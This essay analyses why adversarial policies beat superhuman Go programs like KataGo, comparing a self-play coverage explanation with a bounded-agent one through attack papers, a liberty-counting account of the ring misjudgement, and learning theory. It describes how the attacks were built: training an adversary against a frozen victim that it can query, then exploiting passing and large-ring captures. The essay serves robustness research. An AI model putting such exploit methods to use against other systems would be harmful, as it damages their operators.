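# Blind spots in game-playing AI: a product of self-play, or a feature of every bounded learned agent?

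## The defeats of superhuman Go programs and the two explanations offered

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who holds more of the board at the end wins. Computers played Go badly for decades. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and a year later a stronger version beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie three to nil. Later programs were even further ahead of human players. One of the strongest is KataGo, created by the programmer David Wu. Anyone can download it, and many professionals study with it.

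From late 2022 on, researchers showed that KataGo loses nearly every game to certain opponents that a human amateur can beat. These opponents make only legal moves and win by steering the game into kinds of positions that KataGo badly misjudges. Such a weakness is called a blind spot.

The defeats are undisputed, but people disagree about their cause. One explanation is that KataGo learned through self-play, training on games against copies of itself that hardly ever contained the positions in which it later lost. The other is that any learned agent has limited size and computation, a hard task has more situations than such an agent can get right, and an opponent who searches for its mistakes will find some. On this view, self-play is incidental. Which explanation is right matters well beyond Go, because most of the AI systems that people worry about did not learn mainly through self-play.

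### How the programs play and learn

KataGo follows the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. It combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). The search uses both to look ahead.

It does so by growing a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each round begins at the current position and walks down the tree. Whenever the walk stands at a position $x$ where the program itself is to move, it goes on to the next position $c$ with the largest score

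$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over everything searched so far from $c$ onwards, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the probability that the network gives to the move leading to $c$, $S$ is the number of positions already in the tree from a given point down, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves with high value estimates so far, and the right-hand term favours moves that have a high probability under the network but have been searched little. At the opponent's turns, the walk applies the same rule in reverse to find the move that is worst for the program. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position and the search adds it to the tree. After a fixed number of rounds, the program plays, more or less, the move with the most positions below it in the tree.

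The number of positions the program examines this way before each move is its number of visits, and more visits make it stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which describes the best-known attack, estimates that KataGo's network plays like a weak professional with no search and passes the best humans somewhere beyond 128 visits. The paper puts KataGo at 512 visits more than 600 rating points above the top human, a gap at which the weaker player wins perhaps one game in thirty. But the averages in the formula come from the network's own estimates, so if the network misjudges a whole family of positions in the same direction, examining more of them mostly repeats the error until the search is deep enough to reach the actual loss.

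During training, the program plays a game against itself, using search for both sides. The training procedure then adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the moves that the search preferred and its value closer to the actual result. A better network improves the search, which then supplies better targets for the network. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games. It learned from positions that come up when the program plays itself, with variations that the developers added on purpose. Coverage is the extent to which those positions include the ones that some other opponent could force, and the self-play explanation depends on coverage being poor.

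### Training an opponent to beat one program

Wang and colleagues used KataGo's own training method to train an adversarial policy against it. An adversarial policy is trained to beat one particular opponent, called the victim, and need not be good at Go in general. The victim here was the strongest well-tested KataGo network of the time, which they froze so that it could not learn from its defeats.

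The adversary trained by playing against the victim instead of against itself, and it learned only from its own moves because the goal was to exploit the victim, not imitate it. In ordinary self-play, the search treats the opponent as much like the program itself. That would be a poor assumption here, so the adversary's search drew a move from the victim's actual network at each of the victim's turns. The attacker must therefore be able to run the victim on any position, but doesn't need to see the network's weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo can run it this way.

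An untrained network loses every game to a strong program and learns little from the losses. So the researchers first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo, and moved to a later version each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once they reached the final version, they gradually increased its search, up to 131,072 visits.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by a trick with passing. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The adversary secured one corner and left some stray stones in the victim's area. The victim, which estimated that it was more than a hundred points ahead, passed. The adversary then passed too, and under the scoring rules for computer Go the victim lost the territory around the stray stones. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary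 took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier KataGo network, also without search, lost every game to a script that placed stones at random. Some observers attributed the adversary's wins to a technicality, arguing that KataGo was passing as a polite human would in a won game. Wang and colleagues answer that they had switched off the options for human-style play and that KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on. That seems right, but the attack is weak because even a little search made it fail.

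The researchers therefore added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, confirmed that the first adversary now lost every game, and trained a second one against the patched program. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until about one move before the capture, apparently because its network never learned how such rings can be captured.

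The ring adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at 4,096 visits per move, a setting far above human strength. Against the patched version it won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games. It still won most of its games when the victim searched millions of positions per move, and it won a few games against other superhuman programs that it had never played before. Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100, a graphics processor then common in AI research. Training KataGo took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary needed about 14 per cent as much compute. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent as much compute as KataGo, already won 94 per cent of its games against the patched program.

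Yet amateurs beat the adversary. The project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows ten of its games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points. In the other two its trick failed, and it lost by 155.5 and 231.5 points. No ordinary strong player has results like these. For Wang and colleagues, the mark of a real attack is that the amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. They are right to insist on this, because a stronger Go player trained by a more efficient method would also beat KataGo without revealing a specific weakness.

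The 14 per cent figure assumes an attacker who already has a copy of the victim and can run it as often as they like. It does not cover the effort of attacking a program that the attacker can only play against. The figure also makes the attack look more demanding than it was. Most of the compute went into running the victim with heavy search near the end of the adversary's training, and the adversary played fewer than 2 per cent as many games as KataGo had.

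The result does not depend on a bug unique to KataGo. Wang and colleagues describe concurrent work in which Timbers and colleagues used a similar method on a private replica of AlphaZero, winning 90 per cent of games against the network without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits. The replica's strength is uncertain, with estimates ranging from the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman.

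### Measuring the damage

Game theory has a measure for how badly a player can do against the opponent who suits it worst. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, write $u(\pi,\sigma)$ for the average payoff to an agent that plays strategy $\pi$ against an opponent who plays $\sigma$. The best result that any strategy can guarantee, whatever the opponent does, is the value of the game:

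$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\,u(\pi,\sigma).$$

The exploitability of a given agent $\pi$ is the distance by which its own worst case falls short of that guarantee:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma}\,u(\pi,\sigma).$$

Exploitability is never negative, and is zero only for an agent that secures the full guarantee. Nobody can compute it for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, because nobody can find the worst opponent. But an agent's average result against any opponent gives a lower bound. If a win counts as $+1$ and a loss as $-1$, and colours are drawn at random, then $v^*=0$. A KataGo that wins 2.7 per cent of its games against the ring adversary averages $0.027-0.973=-0.946$, so its exploitability is at least about 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

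Exploitability in wins and losses is a crude measure, so this result is less damning than it sounds. A program that played almost perfectly but gave away two points somewhere in every game would lose nearly every close game to a perfect opponent. Its exploitability would be close to the maximum, although it had no blind spot in any interesting sense. Measuring exploitability in points on the board is better, because a slip then counts as a loss of two points and a captured ring as a loss of more than a hundred. Even this measure leaves out how few resources the attacker needed and how badly it played, which is what surprised people about KataGo's defeats.

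### Four claims

Talk of "vulnerable" Go programs tends to run together several claims that need different evidence. It helps to give each a name.

1. *Error*: the agent makes mistakes somewhere.
2. *Steering*: an opponent can bring about the positions in which it makes them.
3. *Cheapness*: finding such positions costs much less than training the agent did.
4. *Persistence*: after each repair, new positions of the same sort remain to be found.

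Programs will almost inevitably make some mistakes in a game as large as Go. Wang and colleagues assume this from the start, before running any experiments, because perfect play is computationally infeasible.

The fact that an agent misjudges some positions does not mean an opponent can steer it into them. An agent could be wrong about millions of positions that never arise because its own moves would never lead there, and in Go a player needs some cooperation from the opponent to reach most positions. The ring adversary shows that KataGo can be steered this way, since KataGo builds the ring itself through voluntary moves.

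The most important finding was how little computation the attack needed. It won 94 per cent of games after training with 7.6 per cent of the computation used to train the victim. This is startling because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, there is a respectable argument that self-play should uncover any easily found exploit during training and teach the program to counter it. Idealised forms of self-play have even been proven to approach an unexploitable strategy. The attack still took 2,223 processor-days, more than a hobbyist would use, but the comparison with the victim's training is more relevant to how secure a strong program is.

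The claim that blind spots persist after repair has the weakest support in the original work. The researchers repaired the passing trick and then found the ring. KataGo's developers later added ring positions to the training data, and the researchers beat the repaired program again with a further-trained version of their adversary, though it used much the same trick. These two instances do not establish that every repair will leave a blind spot. Wang and colleagues themselves thought it plausible that, after much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too many resources.

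### The two explanations in these terms

On the self-play explanation, all four claims hold for KataGo as it stands because two copies of the same program evaluate positions the same way, so nothing leads either one to steer the game into positions that both misjudge. The errors there go uncorrected (error), an outsider who plays differently can reach them (steering), and finding them takes little search because those positions have not been explored before (cheapness). The errors last only as long as the training data stay narrow (persistence). If the program were trained against a wide enough range of opponents and positions, attacks that take little search to find should run out. An agent that never learned by self-play should not have gaps of this origin, though it might have others if its own data were narrow in some different way.

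Wang and colleagues lean this way when they discuss the passing trick. They conjecture that the victim's estimate goes wrong because games against the adversary are so unlike the games it trained on. As evidence, they report that shortly before the end of those games, the victim's prediction of the final score was typically off by more than 220 points, while the prediction from the adversary's own network was off by less than 2. The adversary's network has 6 layers of processing blocks, and the victim's has 40. A far smaller network can therefore learn to judge these positions once it has seen enough of them, so the victim's error was not due to the size of its network.

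A defender of the bounded-agent explanation can accept all of that. The adversary's network learned to judge one narrow class of positions and plays badly outside it. Even if a network can learn any given class, one network may not be able to learn them all and keep its general strength. On this view, the training data determine where the gaps lie, while limits on size and computation ensure that gaps exist. The gaps persist if repairs are local and the supply of hard positions is practically endless, and agents trained on human examples, or on anything else, should have blind spots of their own. The explanation is weakest on why the attacks take so little compute. The intractability of optimal play implies that some mistakes exist, but not whether an attacker can find them with a tenth of the victim's compute or only with a thousand times as much. Directly after saying that weak spots must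 exist, Wang and colleagues add that these might be very hard to find.

The two explanations therefore differ on whether blind spots persist and on whether agents that did not learn by self-play have them too. If developers add a few thousand ring positions to the training games, both explanations predict that new tricks can still turn up, because the program has not explored the other kinds of positions missing from its training. A test that could separate the explanations has to change the training broadly, with different opponents or a different source of data. It then has to attack the retrained program with a new adversary trained against it, because beating an earlier adversary is very weak evidence that the blind spots are gone.

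Supporters of either explanation can also easily avoid conceding. Whenever a broadly trained agent falls to a new attack, supporters of the self-play explanation can reply that the training was not broad enough. Taken to its end, this reply requires training to cover every position an opponent could force, which is impossible in Go. No finite learner could meet that requirement, so the self-play explanation becomes the same as the bounded-agent one. Supporters of the bounded-agent explanation can still say that gaps remain even if a change in training makes attacks require ten thousand times more compute. They would be right, but the claim would no longer matter. For the dispute to be worth having, the self-play explanation has to mean that some feasible broadening of the data eliminates attacks that need little compute. The bounded-agent explanation has to mean that, under every feasible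 broadening, attacks still need little compute compared with the agent itself.

Both explanations are probably partly true. Self-play might explain why the blind spot that the ring adversary found was so large and so easy to find, while limited capacity might explain smaller blind spots that are harder to find and that no choice of training data would remove. The remaining question is how quickly it gets harder to find another successful attack as training becomes broader.

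### Two hard cases for the definition

A blind spot is a class of positions that an otherwise strong agent misjudges badly and that an opponent can bring about on purpose. Two kinds of event are mostly not evidence about blind spots, although they look like it.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in Seoul by two games to one. It was the first serious match in years between the best human and a program of this class, but the terms favoured Shin, so the result is not directly comparable with the other upsets. He played with a two-stone handicap, which means he had two stones on the board before KataGo made a move. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. He lost the first game heavily, won the second by 4.5 points and won the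 third by 11.5. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), he began the third game with a lead of 18.5 points and a 99 per cent chance of winning.

He won by keeping most of that lead. In the second game he opened with a long corner sequence he knew by heart, which used up a large part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he deliberately gave away points to keep the position simple. The Go teacher Nate Morse, in an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, said that the ring trick was "not at all part" of these wins. Morse also said that KataGo's settings for handicap games, which make it play more aggressively against a weaker opponent, were not fully on.

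The formula for exploitability makes it fairly clear that neither of KataGo's losses as White, by 4.5 and 11.5 points, puts a lower bound above zero on its exploitability. A handicap changes the value of the game. If White starts 18.5 points behind, perfect play by both sides leaves White losing by about 18.5, and no strategy can guarantee a better result. KataGo did better than that in both games. It also made no gross misjudgement, since it correctly evaluated itself as behind from the start. By contrast, a Go expert who co-wrote the attack paper learned the ring trick from the adversary's games and beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones, a handicap that practically decides a game between professionals.

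According to Morse, Shin did use his knowledge that KataGo's search makes no allowance for a human who has memorised the best replies to a hard sequence. This is a sensible way to choose an opening against a machine, but it does not identify a class of positions that the machine evaluates badly. Morse also told Lantz that he fully believes KataGo has other exploitable patterns, harder for people to understand than the ring, and that Shin himself sometimes points to KataGo recommendations that he considers mistaken. Those remarks support the already well-supported claim that KataGo makes errors, but on whether the errors persist they are an informed guess. The match does show that the best human is closer to KataGo, at 20 seconds a move, than many people had supposed. In an interview with 김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*, Shin said that he did not think of it as having beaten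 the AI, and that an even game is still too hard for a human.

The other doubtful case is an attack that does not go through play. In a 2022 experiment discussed by Wang and colleagues, Lan and colleagues added two carefully chosen moves to a Go position. The additions barely changed KataGo's estimate of who was winning at 800 visits, but they made KataGo play poorly with fewer than 50. Wang and colleagues object that the altered record attributes to KataGo a bad move it never chose, and that an attacker who could force moves could force a resignation. This is a good reason not to count the result as a blind spot, since no opponent brought the position about. The result is still useful, because a position that KataGo misplays is evidence of error however it arose. If somebody found a way to reach such positions through ordinary play, opponents could steer KataGo into them.

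In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained attackers to delete legal moves from players in small poker games and two simple grid games. In the largest poker game, which has 5,531 distinct situations for the victim, a player that otherwise roughly broke even lost 0.63 per hand when the deletions were random and 3.00 when the attacker chose them. Exploitability does not measure this loss, because its definition takes the minimum over opponents within a fixed game, and an attacker who removes moves changes the game and with it the value $v^*$. A poker player who may not raise at the crucial moment is worse off however well they play. Kujur's victims kept training under the deletions and did not recover, which is what one would expect if much of the loss came from the reduced game rather than from something they had failed to learn. Finding a blind spot there would require comparing the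 victim with the best play that the remaining moves allow.

Kujur also found that self-play made the damage worse, but this doesn't support the self-play explanation. In those experiments the opponent kept learning while the victim's options shrank, so the extra damage probably came from the opponent getting better at beating a handicapped player.

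## The argument that self-play leaves positions unlearned

KataGo played tens of millions of training games and still misjudges rings of stones that an amateur can handle. The self-play explanation accounts for this with an argument that has four premises:

1. *Narrow sampling*: the games a program plays against itself contain few positions outside its own style of play.
2. *Weighting by frequency*: training reduces errors on common positions much more than errors on rare ones.
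3. *The cheap rule*: if a simple rule is right on nearly all the training positions and a correct rule costs more to learn, training settles on the simple one.
4. *Forcing*: an opponent who wants a rare position can bring it about in game after game.

If all four premises hold, a program can be superb on average and still lose to a weak player who knows how to lead it into positions it hasn't learned. The ring adversary has shown that the forcing premise is true of KataGo. Of the other three, only narrow sampling concerns self-play in particular. Weighting by frequency and the preference for simple rules should affect anything that learns from examples.

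### How KataGo may miscount a ring

KataGo's creator, David Wu, described the most detailed candidate for a simple rule in a 2023 comment on the forum LessWrong. It concerns liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. To judge whether a long chain of stones is safe from capture, a network has to add up liberties that may lie far apart.

KataGo's network is convolutional. It processes the board in layers, and in each layer every point combines its own numbers with those of its immediate neighbours. Wu compares this to "a game of telephone", because information moves only one point per layer and has to pass through dozens of layers to cross the board. (KataGo also has a component that feeds summaries of the whole board back to every point, but a summary of that kind is a poor way to keep track of which stones connect to which.)

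A natural way to count under these limits is to pass running totals along the chain. A stone in the middle of an east-west chain might receive a total of three liberties from the east and one from the west, and touch one empty point itself, to the north. The next layer then passes four to the west and two to the east, and the count for the whole group is five. The method works on any chain without loops, even one with branches, because each liberty reaches a given stone by only one route.

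This way of counting liberties fails when the chain closes into a loop, because the totals can keep circulating. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has three liberties left. After about 20 layers, all three have reached a given stone both clockwise and anticlockwise, so they are counted as six. Another lap makes twelve. A group with three liberties may be close to capture, while a group with twelve is almost always safe. To count correctly, the network would have to track where each liberty came from or which part of the loop a total had already covered, which would take up more of its capacity and be harder to learn.

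Small loops cause no trouble because a few layers are enough to take in the stones around a single empty point, and that shape comes up constantly. Wu estimates that large loops that are not already safe for some other reason occur in probably less than 0.1 per cent of games, and says that in top professional play a notable case turns up only every few years and is usually news. The simple count therefore works in nearly all games.

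One reader objected that miscounting could not fully explain the errors, since KataGo correctly solves other problems in which a surrounded group has liberties inside. Wu replied that this supported the account, because KataGo fails specifically when there is a large loop. In many of the misjudged positions, the error disappears if one edits the board to break the loop, even if the group inside stays surrounded. Wu also manually tested three other AlphaZero-type programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, on positions with loops, and all three badly misjudged them.

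Wang and colleagues found something compatible with this inside the network. They compared its activity on two positions that differ by one stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. Nobody has shown that those channels count liberties, though. The edited positions are good evidence that the closed loop matters, but a network that had never learned that large rings can be captured would fail on the same positions without any double counting.

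Wu was more than 70 per cent confident in the broad claim that convolution and scarce data together are the main reason, though not in every detail. The part about convolution now looks weaker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that ring attacks beat a program built on a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The part about scarce data has held up better. After KataGo's developers set a few tenths of a per cent of its training games to start from ring positions, its predictions for many of those positions changed dramatically within two months.

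### Why a rare error survives training

A small calculation shows how little such an error matters in ordinary play. Suppose a position arises in 0.1 per cent of games, and the program has a 50 per cent chance of making a losing mistake in it. The average cost is

$$0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.0005,$$

or 0.05 percentage points of win rate. Between evenly matched players that is about a third of a rating point, and a developer would have to play about a million test games before the random variation in the win rate shrank to that size. Against an opponent who forces the position every time, the same mistake costs 50 percentage points. The damage grows by a factor of one over the frequency, here a thousand, so the errors that matter least in training can gain the most from being forced.

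Training looks at the average. It adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower

$$L(\theta)=\sum_x d(x)\,\ell(\theta,x),$$

where $d(x)$ is the share of position $x$ in the training data and $\ell(\theta,x)$ is the network's error there. Say that ring positions make up a share $p$ of the data and that a correct rule would reduce the error on each of them by $\Delta$. Say also that the correct rule uses up capacity, which raises the error on every other position by $\delta$. Learning it lowers the average only if

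$$p\,\Delta > (1-p)\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.001$, the correct rule is a net loss if its harm to an ordinary position exceeds about a thousandth of its benefit to a ring position. The true threshold is probably lower, because Wu's figure is a share of games, and a ring is on the board for only part of a game.

All of this assumes that $\delta$ is greater than zero. A network with unlimited capacity and unlimited training would not have to trade accuracy on one position for accuracy on another. It could minimize its error on every position that occurs at all, however rarely. The cheap-rule premise therefore holds only for a learner with limits, so the version of the self-play explanation that best fits Wu's account relies on a premise of the bounded-agent explanation.

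There is fairly direct evidence that a position's frequency affects how well a network learns it in practice. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero networks of many sizes on Connect Four and three other board games. They ranked the positions in Connect Four and Pentago from most to least common, and found that the frequency of the position at rank $n$ fell roughly as $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1. At $\alpha=1$, the thousandth most common position comes up a thousandth as often as the most common one. Connect Four is small enough for a conventional program to solve, so they could compare the networks' estimates with the true values, and they found that the error rose steadily as positions became rarer.

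The rare positions were easier than the common ones, so difficulty doesn't explain why the networks did worse on them. Rare positions mostly come late in the game, when few continuations remain, and the time the solver needed to evaluate positions fell exponentially with rank. The networks did best on the hardest positions, apparently because those came up most often. The networks and games were small, and no one tested the networks with adversarial attacks, but the result supports the frequency premise more directly than any known evidence from Go.

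The pattern has an exception in Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds. Larger networks got better at endgame positions but worse at opening positions, which matter more, and beyond a certain size they became weaker players. Neumann and Gros suspect that these networks learned the openings first and then partly forgot them.

The effect also occurs without self-play. Neumann and Gros cite an experiment in which Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks on human games. Networks trained on every position equally often did better on puzzles than networks trained on positions as often as people play them. This result counts against blaming self-play alone. If a notable ring turns up in professional Go only every few years, a program trained on professional games would hardly ever encounter one either, so by the argument from rarity it should have the same blind spot.

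### When a position never comes up

Extra capacity does not help a learner with positions that never come up, because it has no evidence about them, whereas it has at least a little about rare ones. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, worked out exactly what data a learner needs when it has a fixed set of recorded play and cannot collect more. The learner's task is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ from which neither player gains by switching alone. In a zero-sum game, a player who follows their strategy from such a pair has an exploitability of zero.

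For a single agent with no opponent, the data need only cover the situations that optimal play leads to. Cui and Du prove that in a two-player game the data must cover equilibrium play $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ and also every one-sided deviation from it, meaning $(\mu^*,\nu)$ for every strategy $\nu$ of the second player and $(\mu,\nu^*)$ for every strategy $\mu$ of the first. They give an algorithm that succeeds under this condition and prove that no weaker condition will do. Deviations matter because knowing that a strategy is safe requires knowing what happens when the opponent does something strange against it, and data from two players who both play well never include that.

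The proof uses two small games that have the same payoffs for three of the four combinations of moves and different payoffs for the fourth, which is missing from the data. Cui and Du note that the result also holds when players take turns. In a similar example with turns, the first player chooses *quiet*, which ends the game, or *bold*. After *bold*, the second player chooses *usual* or *odd*. The table gives the first player's payoff under two sets of rules.

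| Line of play | Rules A | Rules B | Occurs in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| *quiet* | 0 | 0 | yes |
| *bold*, then *usual* | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| *bold*, then *odd* | 1 | −1 | never |

Suppose one program plays both sides and starts with the estimate that *odd* is terrible for whoever plays it. As second player it never chooses *odd*, so no result corrects the estimate. Its games are identical under both sets of rules, and from them it learns to open with *bold*. That opening is perfect play under Rules A, but under Rules B it guarantees only −1 in a game worth 0 to the first player, so the program's exploitability is 1.

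A more cautious learner has the same problem. If it plays *bold* with probability $q$, its exploitability is $0.25(1-q)$ under Rules A and $q$ under Rules B. The best compromise is $q=0.2$, which leaves its exploitability at 0.2 under both. A single game in which a player tried *odd* would show which rules apply.

Unlike this learner, KataGo keeps generating new games, and its search has the rules of Go built in, so with enough lookahead it could work out the value of any ring. But as in the toy game, both players share the mistake. If a ring appears and neither copy attacks it, the ring survives and the result of the game seems to confirm the wrong estimate. The problem is therefore worse than the rarity of rings alone would imply, because some of the few examples the network sees may reinforce its error.

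### What the convergence proofs require

Proofs that idealised self-play approaches an unexploitable strategy seem to contradict this argument. The proofs Wang and colleagues cite go back to a 1951 paper by G. W. Brown. In Brown's procedure, fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of everything the other has played so far. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who answers only the opponent's latest choice cycles from rock to paper to scissors forever. If both players instead reply to the whole record, their average play approaches one third of each move, which nobody can exploit.

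The theorem is correct, but it assumes that training can compute the "best possible reply", which would require already having a way to find the attack. The best reply to KataGo would win at least as often as the ring attack does, so a training procedure that could compute it would have found this kind of weakness early on. KataGo's training instead uses a search that relies on the network's own estimates and finds only a modest improvement on its current play.

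Other proofs require systematic exploration instead of perfect replies. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave a method of this kind, and *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) gave much more efficient ones. One of these keeps a high and a low estimate of the payoff for every combination of moves in every position. It widens the gap between them by a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of times the combination has come up. An untried move therefore looks promising to the player who could make it. In the toy game, this method would soon try *odd* and learn which rules apply.

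The price is the number of games. For a game with $S$ positions, $A$ and $B$ possible moves for the two players and at most $H$ steps, the most economical method of Bai and colleagues comes within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium after a number of games on the order of

$$\frac{H^6\,S\,(A+B)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. A later paper, *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020), reduces $H^6$ to $H^3$ at the cost of replacing $A+B$ with $AB$, but $S$ stays where it is. It has to, because there is a matching lower bound: in the worst case, no method can avoid a cost proportional to the number of positions. For Go, even one game per position would be about $10^{164}$ times as many games as KataGo had trained on.

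The lower bound applies to games in which experience of one position gives no information about any other. Go is much easier to learn than such games, or KataGo could not have become superhuman. KataGo needs so few games because its network generalises from the positions it has seen to similar ones. But the guarantee covers only learners that treat every position separately, so it does not extend to a network that generalises, and the ring is a case where KataGo's network generalised wrongly.

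Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, analyse a method closer to how Go programs learn. It is modelled on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, and alternates between exploring positions, improving the estimates for them by search, and training a model on the improved estimates. They prove that it approaches the equilibrium values, provided that the exploration visits a representative sample of the whole space of positions. The narrow-sampling premise is that self-play does not visit such a sample. If $d$ numbers describe a position, a version that explores at random needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(d+4)}$ steps to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, so halving the error multiplies the number of steps by 64 when $d$ is 2 and by 16,384 when $d$ is 10. Any method needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(d+2)}$ steps.

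Bai and colleagues prove that the attacker's task, learning the best reply to a fixed opponent, can be as hard as a standard problem for which computer scientists believe no efficient method exists. But their definition allows opponents whose moves depend on the whole history of play. A frozen KataGo responds mainly to the position on the board, and Cui and Du point out that the game becomes a one-player problem against that kind of opponent. The attacker then needs to find only one good line of play among all those the defender has to be ready for.

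### What more varied training achieved

KataGo's training already varies some starting positions deliberately. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how some games start after several random moves drawn from KataGo's own policy, and others from slightly modified positions from earlier games. Both methods begin with KataGo's own play, so they probably widen the range of positions without moving very far from its style.

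In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, trained a team of ten AlphaZero chess players inside a single network, with an extra input indicating which of the ten was playing. One player trained only to win. The other nine also earned a reward for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The team played no more training games in total than an ordinary AlphaZero, yet its strongest member was about 30 rating points stronger. The advantage grew to 50 points when the researchers used results from other games to pick the most suitable member for each opening.

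The team also solved more puzzles than ordinary AlphaZero. But with the largest network training run and the most search, choosing among the members' answers added little to the best member's score on four of the five puzzle sets, and about 9 percentage points on the fifth. More elaborate ways of pairing members for games brought no substantial gains. Diversity helped, but not enough to suggest that it would eliminate blind spots.

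A different experiment in the same paper produced a much larger effect. Zahavy and colleagues collected positions that people had found or composed to fool chess programs. One set has 53 positions, including some associated with the physicist Roger Penrose and many fortresses, in which the weaker side can hold a draw with far fewer pieces. Ordinary AlphaZero, searching a million steps per position, solved 3.64 per cent of this set. When the researchers let it start training games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96.23 per cent. On a smaller set of puzzles that require several correct moves in a row, the same change raised the score from 11.76 to 76.47 per cent. Adding positions from the middle of the solutions and more random exploration raised that score to 94.11 per cent.

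This is probably the best evidence for the narrow-sampling premise. The network was no bigger and the algorithm was essentially the same, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why AlphaZero originally failed on these positions. The network could learn them through self-play once they were introduced into its games.

The learning didn't spread far, however. When AlphaZero trained on a random part of the fortress set, it solved 88.24 per cent of the rest. When it trained on one of the Penrose positions and the researchers tested it on another, it solved 11.76 per cent. Broad coverage would therefore require many different kinds of strange position, each of which someone or something must first find. The puzzles also show only that the program makes errors in these positions, not that an opponent could steer it into them, because people set them up on the board instead of reaching them against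 a resisting program.

Choosing starting positions automatically would remove the need for people to collect puzzles. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) start training games from an archive of positions reached in earlier games or searches. Their method, Go-Exploit, learned faster than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go, and its value estimates were more accurate. But Tsai and colleagues found that the advantage fades late in training. Go-Exploit picks from the archive at random, and by then the program has mastered most of the archived positions.

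Tsai and colleagues return to the positions that the program misjudged most. They measure this by what they call regret. If $V(s_i)$ is the search's estimate for the move it chose at step $i$, and the game ended at step $T$ with result $z$, the regret of the position at step $t$ is

$$R(s_t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\bigl(V(s_i)-z\bigr)^2,$$

roughly the average squared gap between the estimates from that point on and what actually happened. The method keeps a store of high-regret positions and starts about half the training games from them. Across 9-by-9 Go, Othello and the connection game Hex, it finished 77 rating points above AlphaZero on average. The researchers also applied it to a strong 9-by-9 Go program that had almost stopped improving. Its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3 to 78.2 per cent, while the same amount of further training with ordinary self-play brought it to only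 70.2 per cent and Go-Exploit left it at 69.2. The average regret of the stored Go positions fell from 0.655 to 0.296 before they left the store, so the program was correcting many of its mistakes.

These are good results against ordinary opponents, but the method might well miss a ring. Regret compares the program's estimates with the results of its own games. If neither copy attacks the ring, the estimate and the result agree, and the regret is close to zero. The method also ranks positions that came up only in the search, but it does so with a network trained on the regret in those same games. A ring would enter the store only after one copy happened to capture it.

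## The argument that limited size and computation leave gaps whatever the data

The bounded-agent explanation starts from the point, which Wang and colleagues also make, that perfect play in Go is intractable. That implies errors, but not that anyone can find them cheaply. An argument that blind spots are inevitable therefore needs a premise for each of the four claims:

1. *Hardness* (error): perfect play takes more computation than the agent has, so it gets some positions wrong.
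2. *Reach* (steering): an opponent can force the agent into some of those positions.
3. *Search* (cheapness): an attacker can find one of them for much less than it cost to train the agent.
4. *Supply* (persistence): any feasible repair leaves others to be found.

None of these premises mentions training data, so if they hold at all, they hold for a program trained on anything.

### What complexity theory proves about Go

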